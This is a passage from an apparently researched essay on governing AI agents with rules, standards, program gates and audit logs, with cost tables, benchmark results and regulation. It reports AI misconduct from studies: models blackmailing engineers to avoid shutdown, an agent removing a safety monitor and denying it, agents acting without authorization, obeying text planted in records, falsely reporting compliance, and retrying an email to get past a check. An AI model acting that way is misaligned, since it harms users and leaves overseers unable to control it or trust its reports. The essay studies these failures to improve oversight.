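With these invented figures, the two savings cancel out and the break-even returns to 1,000 decisions. The cost of reaching that point falls from $11,000 to $3,000, but the choice between a rule and a standard is the same as before. Other figures would move the break-even up or down. Cheap language models therefore strengthen the case for both rules and standards, and people who cite them as a reason to abandon rules, or to write many more, are counting only one of the two savings.

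The calculation so far leaves out mistakes. Suppose the rule gives a bad result in one case in 100 and the standard in one case in 200, and each bad result costs $500. This adds $5 to each decision under the rule and $2.50 under the standard. If people apply the standard, the break-even rises to about 1,385 decisions. If a model applies it for $2, the standard costs $4.50 per decision and the rule $6, so the rule costs more at any number of decisions. Once decisions are this cheap, the error rates matter more than the costs of writing and applying the norm. For a rule that a model drafted, the error rate has to include mistakes in translation, which a gate repeats on every call.

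Kaplow also argues that people follow rules more closely when they can easily find out what the rules require, whereas what a standard requires may be settled only after they have acted. This matters less for an agent behind a gate, because the gate can have a model apply the standard to a call the agent proposes before the call runs. The passenger has no such check before she buys a ticket.

### Instructing agents through law

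Nay argues that nobody can list in advance everything an agent should and shouldn't do, and illustrates this with an imaginary AI financial adviser. The client first asks it to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and it chooses an extremely risky strategy. Its designers then tell it to maximise the probability that she will have enough to live on comfortably. It builds up a fortune that exists only on paper, because selling the assets would destroy their value. A more capable version might bet against certain companies and then cause a plane crash that hurts them.

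Nay's remedy is to instruct the agent with legal standards, above all the fiduciary duty, which requires someone who manages another person's affairs to act in that person's interest. Nay argues that legal language strikes a better balance than programming languages, which are consistent but literal, or ordinary language, which is flexible but inconsistent. This is because a legal term like "fiduciary" carries a lot of context, so nobody would have to tell the adviser separately that wealth the client can't spend is useless to her.

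This works only if the model knows what the term means. Nay tested models on thousands of questions made from US court opinions about fiduciary duties. A model from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 got 27% right, worse than chance, and two later models got 73% and 78%. These models are now very old, and scores were rising. But the test measures whether a model recognises a breach in a description, and an adviser could recognise a breach and still commit one.

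The fiduciary duty also doesn't obviously rule out the plane crash, because the passengers aren't the adviser's clients. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues address this gap in *Law-Following AI* (2025) by arguing that agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse illegal instructions. Their proposal covers a broad set of legal requirements, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and concentrates on high-stakes settings such as government. The threat of later liability is a weak safeguard there, because an official who orders something illegal may be immune from lawsuits.

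O'Keefe and colleagues object to the older idea of hard-coding a few formal rules into an agent before it is deployed. Such rules cover only the dilemmas that somebody foresaw. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, legal scholars favoured the idea because they assumed that computers couldn't interpret open-textured laws in natural language. Current models can read statutes "with some reliability" and look up new cases, and they could learn to consult a lawyer when a question is hard.

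This is a good argument against trying to hard-code the whole law. It is a weaker argument against also hard-coding a few prohibitions, since a model that understands a law may still break it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents might not follow the law by default, so they want the law to require designers to build agents that do.

### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI has recently moved some way towards standards. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, is an English text that no program could apply, although OpenAI has called it a "formal framework" (OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026)). In October 2026 the company retired much of the detailed guidance on style and reorganised the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and open, helping people to choose for themselves, and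 acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address.

The change is smaller than this suggests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The chain of command, which settles whose instructions prevail, is fundamentally the same, as are the "red-line principles" on human safety and human rights from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Mowshowitz still classes the document as rules of action, in contrast to the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, which emphasises character. Some of the advice OpenAI cut, such as "love humanity" and "be curious", was also vaguer than anything it kept. Mowshowitz thinks it was a mistake to treat that advice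 as a matter of style.

The revision does give more weight to the spirit of an instruction. For example, under the revised Spec, the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly. One sentence like this can close loopholes that no list of rules would anticipate, but it doesn't settle every case. Rossi asked to upgrade to economy in order to change his flights, and the models that considered his request disagreed about whether this evaded the ban on basic economy changes or used a permission that the airline gave him.

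The Spec warns against literal obedience and also against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. GPT may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat that prediction as the user's decision. The Spec leaves little to judgement on side effects, which GPT must treat as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation. A rule makes sense here because a model free to judge for itself could excuse almost any harm by concluding that it was only a test.

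Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so models and readers don't learn from them how to handle hard cases. This is a more serious fault in a standard than in a rule. Much of what lawyers know about a standard like "reasonable" comes from disputes in which both sides had a point.

OpenAI tested how closely its models follow the Spec and found overall compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These models came out before the revision, and the tests cover everything from tone to safety, so the rates don't show how often a model crossed a serious limit. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before the revision, it had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then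 denied doing so. No reading of "honesty and transparency" allows that, so better-worded standards wouldn't have helped.

### Whether judgement carries over

A model can fail to meet a standard by misunderstanding it, or by understanding it but not following it. Training would have to prevent the second failure even in situations it did not cover, since those are where standards are supposed to be better than rules.

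The best evidence that this is possible comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In earlier experiments with fictional dilemmas, models from several companies had sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its behaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite a different task. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Teaching reasons therefore seems to carry over better than teaching cases, which favours standards. But blackmail is not a borderline case, and the experiments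 don't show that a model trained this way would judge "health reasons" as the airline intended.

Some of the training carried over and some didn't, so a company that relies on a model's judgement has to find out which kind its model has had, and it can't test situations it hasn't thought of. Text in the prompt is no substitute for training that carries over, because the firms in the simulated market colluded about as much after reading a ban on collusion.

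Some standards also refer to practices that no document describes. The revised Spec, for instance, has a new default about following relevant social norms. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can learn such norms by watching. In its simulated cafés and shops, a newcomer has a simple task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and everyone there is subject to a hidden norm. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model can't know them already. One might prescribe which door to leave by, another a zigzag queue, and another where each social group may sit.

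The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. It sees what the others do, and anyone who breaks the norm is marked with a red X for one step. At least one of the others breaks it in every episode. The newcomer then has to apply what it has inferred, without further feedback, in the same layout and in a new one. Li and colleagues designed the test so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. The best language model completed its task without a violation in only 55.3% of test episodes. The models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026.

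The models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from seeing others sanctioned or behaving well. Fine-tuning helped only a little. An agent like this has to break an unwritten norm before it learns it, which is a poor way for the airline's agent to learn what customers find insulting.

The test is harsher than real life in one respect, because an arbitrary norm has no purpose that a model could reason from. "Health reasons" has a purpose, as do most of a company's policies, so I don't expect the result to carry over to standards whose purpose is clear from the text. For local customs, it is probably easier to write them down.

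### Who can contest a verdict

A passenger who loses under a rule knows what to dispute. She can show that her ticket isn't basic economy, or that the rule on the airline's website is different, and any employee can check both. Under a standard, she has to argue that the judgement was wrong, and someone has to hear the argument. In a court, a judge hears it and gives reasons, and she can appeal to a higher court.

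If a model applies the airline's standard, asking it again may produce a different answer, but that does not amount to an appeal. A second model may misread the standard in the same way as the first.

The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues has an advantage here because its standards are public laws. If an agent misreads one, a court can settle the correct reading for everyone. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models, while developers and users direct the model within those boundaries. Under the value of care, the model should attend to the circumstances of the people its work affects, but those people may be neither users nor developers, and they may never learn that a model weighed their interests. OpenAI does ask the public where it disagrees with the balance in the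 new Spec, which lets people object to the text, but a passenger who is wrongly refused needs a way to object to the decision.

A company should at least tell the passenger that a model made the decision and name an employee who can overturn it. The cost of appeals belongs in the standard's cost per decision. If one in 20 refused passengers appeals and each appeal takes $40 of an employee's time, each refusal costs another $2 on average, as much as the model's decision in the table.

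### Rules for grave and frequent cases

Most working designs mix rules and standards. The Model Spec does so by varying who can override a norm. Nobody outside OpenAI can override its root-level rules. A user can explicitly override the user-level principles, and even an implicit sign that the user wants something else is enough to override the guidelines below them.

Kaplow's formula suggests writing rules for frequent cases. Suppose the airline gets 10,000 cancellation requests, and the database settles 9,000 of them, because the booking is new, the airline cancelled the flight or the ticket is business class. The other 1,000 depend on whether the customer has a health reason. Suppose also that a rule for only the 9,000 easy requests costs $3,000 to write, because most of the work on a complete rule goes into unusual illnesses. The other costs are as before:

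| | People apply the standard ($10) | A model applies it ($2) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for all requests | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Standard for all requests | $101,000 | $21,000 |
| Rule for the 9,000, standard for the rest | $23,000 | $15,000 |

When people do the judging, the complete rule is cheapest, and the airline would choose the mixture only to avoid bad results in unusual cases. When a model does the judging, the mixture is cheapest even if we ignore mistakes. The mixture requires a program that can tell the easy requests from the others. That is simple here, because a request goes to the model only if all three database checks fail, but it is much harder when an unusual case looks like an ordinary one.

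A rule can be worth writing even for rare decisions if mistakes are serious enough. Suppose sending a customer's record to an impostor costs $1 million, and a model applying a standard makes this mistake once more per 1,000 requests than a model applying a rule. The standard then adds an average of $1,000 to the cost of each decision, so a rule that costs $9,000 more to write pays for itself after about nine decisions. The error rate is hard to know, particularly when attackers are looking for a message that fools the model, which is another reason to use a rule.

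But the hospital's request for the allergy record is also a serious case, and there the rule leads to a bad result. Letting the model alert an employee, but not lift the rule, limits the harm from impostors while ensuring the hospital still gets a response.

Part of a standard can become a rule as requests come in. If passengers keep asking whether jet lag is a health reason, the airline can decide the question once and add one sentence to the rule. If that costs $200 and saves $1 per request, it pays for itself after 200 requests. Passengers can also read the answer before they buy the insurance.

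## How much compliance hybrid systems deliver, and what their records prove

Kaplow's calculation assumes that a company can turn its frequent cases into rules that a program applies. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure how much of a real policy can be turned into such rules. They study symbolic guardrails, their term for ordinary program checks on an agent's actions, as opposed to a second language model that monitors the first.

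### Norms that nobody has stated

A program can enforce a norm only if somebody has stated it. Hong and colleagues searched for benchmarks that test whether tool-using agents behave safely and found 80, published up to March 2026. Of these, 49 give the agent no safety policy, and another 19 give only goals, such as not fulfilling "anything unsafe", without explaining what counts as unsafe. Together these make up 85% of the total. Of the other 12, five were too unclear to classify, two have checkable requirements for single tasks, and five have general rules that an outsider could check against the agent's actions.

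Unstated norms are hard to satisfy even in principle. The AgentHarm benchmark requires agents to refuse to forge a passport but never gives them the rule that safety ranks above the user's request. One CRMArena-Pro task requires the agent to refuse to say whether a sales lead is qualified, and another requires it to answer nearly the same question, so no single rule fits both.

All five benchmarks with general rules test agents with a narrow task, four in customer service and one in a car's voice assistant. The other 20 benchmarks for narrow agents have no general rules, and neither do any of the 55 for general-purpose agents. A narrow task makes it possible to list the rules, but someone still has to write them down. Benchmarks reflect what researchers care about, and a company with a written refund policy may already be further along than the benchmarks suggest.

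### The share a program can enforce

Hong and colleagues then went sentence by sentence through three policies, for the airline, the car assistant, and an assistant that handles electronic patient records. They dropped sentences that only give information or that no agent could fulfil, which left 126 requirements. For each, they asked whether any of six kinds of program check could enforce it. A program can check a call's arguments against the database, restrict the format of the model's output, enforce an order of calls with temporal logic, track where data goes, ask the customer for confirmation without the model, or send a fixed text, such as a standard summary after a cancellation.

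| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by a program | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Patient records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Checking only a call's arguments was enough for about two thirds of the 93. Only five needed temporal logic or data-flow tracking, all of them in the patient-records policy. That number is low partly because of a design choice. LeanGuard uses temporal logic for the airline's confirmation rule, but if a program shows the customer the details and asks for a yes, there is no need to search the conversation for one.

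For the two policies that people wrote, the share is 86%. GPT-5.2 and an automated hazard analysis produced the patient-records policy, because that benchmark had none, so the 74% depends heavily on requirements that no hospital wrote. A requirement counts as "enforceable" if a program could check it given the necessary knowledge. Ten of the patient-records requirements need medical knowledge that the researchers didn't have, such as suitable dosage units. If those ten don't count as enforceable, the overall share falls to 66%. The share also depends on how a policy is divided into requirements, and Kang and colleagues split the same airline policy into 43, not 51.

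The count also gives every sentence the same weight, although some norms come up far more often than others. When the gate in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* ran on the airline's tasks, it blocked 33 calls. Of these, 14 were cancellations the customer wasn't entitled to, eight had the wrong amount of compensation, and six would have changed basic economy flights. A company could therefore prevent much of the damage with a few rules, but it could also enforce 74% of the sentences in its policy and still miss the most important one.

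### The four kinds that resist

The remaining 33 requirements fall into four groups:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Tone and style | a medical assistant must stay neutral and not offer medical judgement |
| No fabrication | the airline's agent must not give information that came from neither the customer nor a tool |
| Set procedure | when booking, the agent must first get the customer's details and then the trip details |
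| Common sense | the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it |

Most of these rules concern what an agent says and when it says it, which a gate on tool calls doesn't check. Hong and colleagues suggest rewriting some of them so that a program can help. A company could enforce the booking procedure by giving each stage to a separate agent. It could also block the compensation tool until the customer writes the exact word "compensation". That condition is easy to check, but the tool stays blocked for a customer who asks for "something for my trouble", and the agent can still promise compensation in a message. For the other rules, Hong and colleagues recommend using a language model as a judge, and accept that it will miss some violations.

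### Zero violations

In the experiment, the agents received the full policy in their prompts and worked with or without the program checks. The simulated users in the last row tried to make the agent break a rule.

| Tasks | Model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Success, no checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline (50) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
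| Car assistant (100) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Patient records (300) | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Patient records, hostile users (50) | GPT-5 | 62% | – | – |

With the checks, no row had any violations. Task success clearly improved for the car assistant and the patient records, but the airline's gains are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers' explanation, which is the same as for other gates, is that an agent can try something permitted after a refusal.

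In a third set-up, the agents for patient records had two general tools for web requests instead of eight specific ones. Violations were more common, at 39% in ordinary tasks and 78% with hostile users. Narrower tools therefore reduced violations even without added rules.

With the checks on, the violation count has to be zero, because the same code blocks calls and decides what counts as a violation. The count covers only requirements that a program can enforce, and it would be zero even if the code had misread the policy. Some of the violations recorded without the checks are also doubtful. Several checks need an extra argument, such as the customer's identity for a cancellation. The researchers paused the agent, asked it to repeat the call with that argument, and counted the task as unsafe if it couldn't.

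Measures that don't share the gate's code give better evidence. The car benchmark scores compliance with the whole policy separately, partly using a language model, and the checks raised that score from 0.83 to 0.97. Yu and colleagues wrote separate rules to measure their gate and still found violations in 2.6% of the airline changes and 6.9% of the retail ones, so a violation rate of a few percent is a more realistic expectation than zero.

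### Newer models

Without any checks, the violation rate in the airline tasks was 52% with GPT-4o and 20% with GPT-5. Both models are now old, and if models keep improving, a gate will have fewer violations to block.

The evidence on compliance is scattered because every study counts something different. In the FORGE experiments by Palumbo and colleagues, which ran three leading models on airline and shop tasks, the gate refused at least one call in 33 of 150 airline task-model pairs and 72 of 342 shop pairs. Small models do far worse. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports at least one violation in 123 of 164 airline and shop runs by GLM-4.7-Flash, and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B.

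*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 555 customer-service and sales tasks. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems respected them in 91.2% of trials but did everything the task required in only 66.8%. An agent can respect a prohibition by doing nothing, so a compliance rate means little without a success rate.

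The most recent models appear in a study from the same month. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, gave 19 models 41 office tasks in a simulated company, three times each. A gateway blocked every change the agents tried to make. In most tasks it told them that it had refused the request and that nothing had changed. Code flagged suspicious runs and a person decided each one, counting a blocked attempt as if it had succeeded. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation:

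| Violation | Runs |
|---|---|
| False claim about an action or a record | 290 |
| Following misleading text planted in the records | 266 |
| Sending sensitive data to the wrong people | 249 |
| A promise that no record supports | 93 |
| An action that a stated policy forbids | 13 |
| Refusing a legitimate request | 7 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rates, at 22% each. Amazon's Nova Pro was close, at 23%, but it completed only 30 of its 123 runs correctly, compared with 88 for GPT-6 Astra.

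Only 13 runs contained the kind of violation that a gate stops most easily, and almost all of these were attempts to purge records that the company had to keep. Few of the 41 tasks invite an agent to break an explicit prohibition, and most of the prompts contained no rules about safety, so the low count doesn't show that current models obey company policies. It does suggest that the remaining problems lie in false claims and unsupported promises, which fall under "no fabrication", one of the four kinds of rule that are hard to program. A fixed text that reports the tool's actual result could prevent some of them.

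### What an auditor needs

Compliance rates come from benchmarks, where researchers know the right answer. A company that has to explain a particular refusal to a passenger needs an audit record, even if the outcome was good. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined customer-service runs with a perfect benchmark score and found that agents had still broken required procedure, for example by doing arithmetic themselves when the policy required a calculator.

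*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a record's quality by what someone could later decide from it alone. An auditor may find that the agent complied, that it broke the norm, or that the record doesn't settle the matter. The auditor must reach the third finding whenever every relevant entry lacks a field the norm depends on. If the airline's log contains every tool call but not the customer's messages, nobody can decide from it whether the agent got the customer's required yes.

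The other example is an agent that sends an email after a person approved it. The log doesn't show that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, or that the agent changed the text and tried again. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get around the check.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes one record for each decision. Each record contains the policy clauses behind the decision and everyone on whose behalf the agent acted, from the user down through any other agents. It also includes whether the refusal or permission took effect. If the gate refused Rossi's change but the booking system made it anyway, a record of the decision alone would be misleading.

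The designs differ in whether the record identifies the norm and the facts behind a decision, whether someone can replay the decision, whether the record covers every action, and whether it shows that the formal norm means the same as the written rule.

| Design | Norm and facts | Replay | Every action | Formal norm matches the written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only agent | only in the agent's own account | no, the model may decide differently | tool calls, if the application logs them | there is no formal norm, and the model's reading of the rule stays hidden |
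| Model as judge | yes, but the reasons may not be what decided the verdict | partly, the same input may get a new verdict | whatever the judge receives, including messages | same as above |
| Programmed gate | yes, exactly as the program used them | yes, if the rules and facts are saved | only calls that pass through the gate | no, though the clause can stand beside the rule |
| Gate with model-judged predicates | the rule exactly, some facts only as a model's answer | yes with the saved answer, not necessarily with a new one | only calls that pass through the gate | no, and the question to the model must also match the rule |

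### The agent's own account

The only explanation of a prompt-only agent's decision is what the agent writes about it. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow long company handbooks, concludes that the agent's report on itself is the least reliable part of a run. Agents often ran a required check and then acted against its result, or skipped the check and continued as if it had passed. In one personnel task, GPT-5.5 dismissed people from the company's systems without authorization and then described this as completing required actions.

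In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), judges compared agents' final reports with the rules the agents had broken. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases and Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19, while Qwen 3.8 27B (10 cases) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (5 cases) never did. The results cover few cases and mostly small open models, but the models with the most violations were also less likely to disclose them. A company that relies on such reports would therefore learn least about the agents that break the most rules.

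Using a separate model as judge avoids relying on the agent to report its own violations, and the judge can read the agent's messages. But the judge's explanation may be wrong even when its verdict is right. In the ShieldAgent study, for example, a GPT-4o guard identified fewer than a third of the broken rules. When given explicit rules, the model that Ravindran and Deochake tested judged calls as well as their logic program did, but only the program produced a derivation that anyone can rerun.

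### Replaying a decision

Replaying a decision requires a program that always gives the same answer and a record of both the facts as they were at the time and the exact version of the norm base. Rossi's cabin may have changed since the refusal, and the airline may have edited the rule. The log of the simulated market's institution keeps such a record with its manifest.

*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested how much the organization of a record matters, using a system in which language models develop trading strategies. A language model acting as auditor received the files from 44 runs in different forms. When the files were arranged by stage of work and linked to one another, the auditor found all the evidence it was asked for and could reconstruct all 44 decisions. When it received the same files without that arrangement, it found 43% of the evidence and could reconstruct none of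 the decisions.

When a model judges a predicate, the record can store the question, the text the model read and its answer. Suppose the model decided that "my daughter has a fever" is a health reason. Running the program again with the stored answer reproduces the refund but doesn't check whether the answer was right. A reviewer can check it by reading one sentence from the customer, which is much easier than reviewing a verdict on the whole policy.

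### A flawless record of a wrong decision

Suppose Rossi asks only for the upgrade to economy, which the policy permits and the NOMOS rule blocks. The audit record would contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | AIR-AUTO-FBD-03 |
| Clause | "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" |
| Fact | cabin: basic economy, from the reservation database |
| Decision | block |

Every entry is true. The rule exists, the clause comes word for word from the policy, and the cabin is correct. The program returns the same refusal each time it runs. An auditor comparing decisions with the norm base would find that the gate followed its rules perfectly, but Rossi would still have lost an upgrade he was entitled to.

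The clause in the record makes this error harder to notice, because it supports the refusal. The permission for cabin changes is in a different sentence of the policy, and there is no reason for the record to include it. Finding the error requires comparing the refusals with the whole policy, as Yu and colleagues did with a language model. An audit of decisions only checks whether the program followed the formal norm, so a separate audit of the translation is needed to check whether that norm is the right one.

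A false fact, such as the wrong cabin, leads to the same result, and a signature would prove only that nobody had changed the record since it was signed.

### Harm without a broken rule

An agent can also respect each norm and still cause the harm the norms were meant to prevent. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe how this happens when a gate checks one step at a time. In their example, an agent may spend up to $100 on each purchase of office supplies and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each passes the check on single purchases, but no step checks the day's total, which is $270.

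In another example, an insurer must refer any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The first document lists $210,000, so the gate correctly lets the application through. A later document lists another $75,000 in losses, which brings the total to $285,000. The system misses the referral because the step that reads this document has no referral rule, and the step with the rule has already finished.

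A more accurate gate at either step wouldn't help, because the necessary information isn't available at either step. The remedy is to recalculate the total from the original documents just before the insurer commits itself, which works because someone has stated the limit. Kurady and colleagues illustrate the problem with constructed cases and don't measure how often it occurs in real companies.

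Sometimes the norm base has no rule for the harm. In *AUDAGENT*, Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) built a program that compares an agent's handling of personal data with the privacy policy it is supposed to follow. Many of the policies had no explicit safeguard for highly sensitive data such as US social security numbers, and agents based on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models passed such numbers to outside tools without refusing. An audit against those policies could find full compliance, so the researchers added a rule that blocks these numbers regardless of the policy.

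An agent can also cause harm through a message. In one of Sadon and colleagues' tasks, a clinic wants to correct a patient's allergy in its records, and the gateway refuses the change. If the agent then tells the clinic that the record is up to date, no forbidden tool call has run, but the clinic may treat the patient based on false information. This mistake can happen whenever a gate refuses a call, so a company needs to check what the agent tells people after a refusal.

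The norm itself can also be at fault. In another task, the company instructs the agent never to tell customers that a refund has been refused, but to say that the request is with the finance department, though nobody has sent it there. An agent that obeys has a perfect compliance record but leaves the customer waiting for a decision that will never come. Sadon and colleagues count obedience as the violation in this task.

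### Who writes the log

These questions assume that the log describes what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 widely available frameworks for running agents and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them. Three kept a log that the framework itself writes and only adds to, and the other thirteen kept no such log.

A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a numerical fingerprint of the one before, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added one to a coding agent's log and then made the software write false entries as it ran. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after they were written.

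Logs also have gaps when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the software rejected them and recorded neither the model's reply nor the rejection. This or a similar gap occurred in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, yet the records looked complete.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal tampering. Dai and colleagues altered one entry in each of 115 records and asked language models and people whether someone had tampered with the records. One of the best models noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the untouched records. A panel of people noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

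A second log worked much better. A program outside the agent's software recorded everything that passed between the software and the model, as well as the agent's actions. Comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 untouched records. A gate between an agent and its tools could keep a second log of tool calls in the same way. But if the airline runs both the agent and the gate, that log would not convince a passenger who distrusts the airline.

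These tests cover software that companies can deploy, mostly for programming, rather than any particular company's records. No one seems to have published an audit of a hybrid system in everyday commercial use.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators have so far required logs without specifying what the logs must prove. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. An airline's booking agent probably isn't a high-risk system. The duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the rest. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the recorded events must include those that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, but the system doesn't have to record which rule it applied.

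Technical standards are supposed to add the detail. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* reported in June 2026 that neither the international standard on AI logging nor its European counterpart was final. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), carries a warning not to call it a European Standard yet. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the draft covers how to choose which events to log and what operators need for monitoring.

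In the United States, FINRA, which oversees securities brokers, published observations on AI agents on 27 January 2026, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). FINRA warns in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that long chains of reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace. In *GenAI*, it suggests that firms consider how to track and restrict an agent's actions and decisions, but it prescribes no form of evidence. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* describes strong logging as an emerging baseline expectation, although no formal rule changes have appeared yet.

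The most specific guidance is voluntary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls, results, reasoning and rejected plans, and let users inspect what the agent did for them. It also recommends that companies that deploy agents protect these logs against tampering. A company that followed this advice could show what its agent did with Rossi's request, but someone would still need to compare the rule with the policy.
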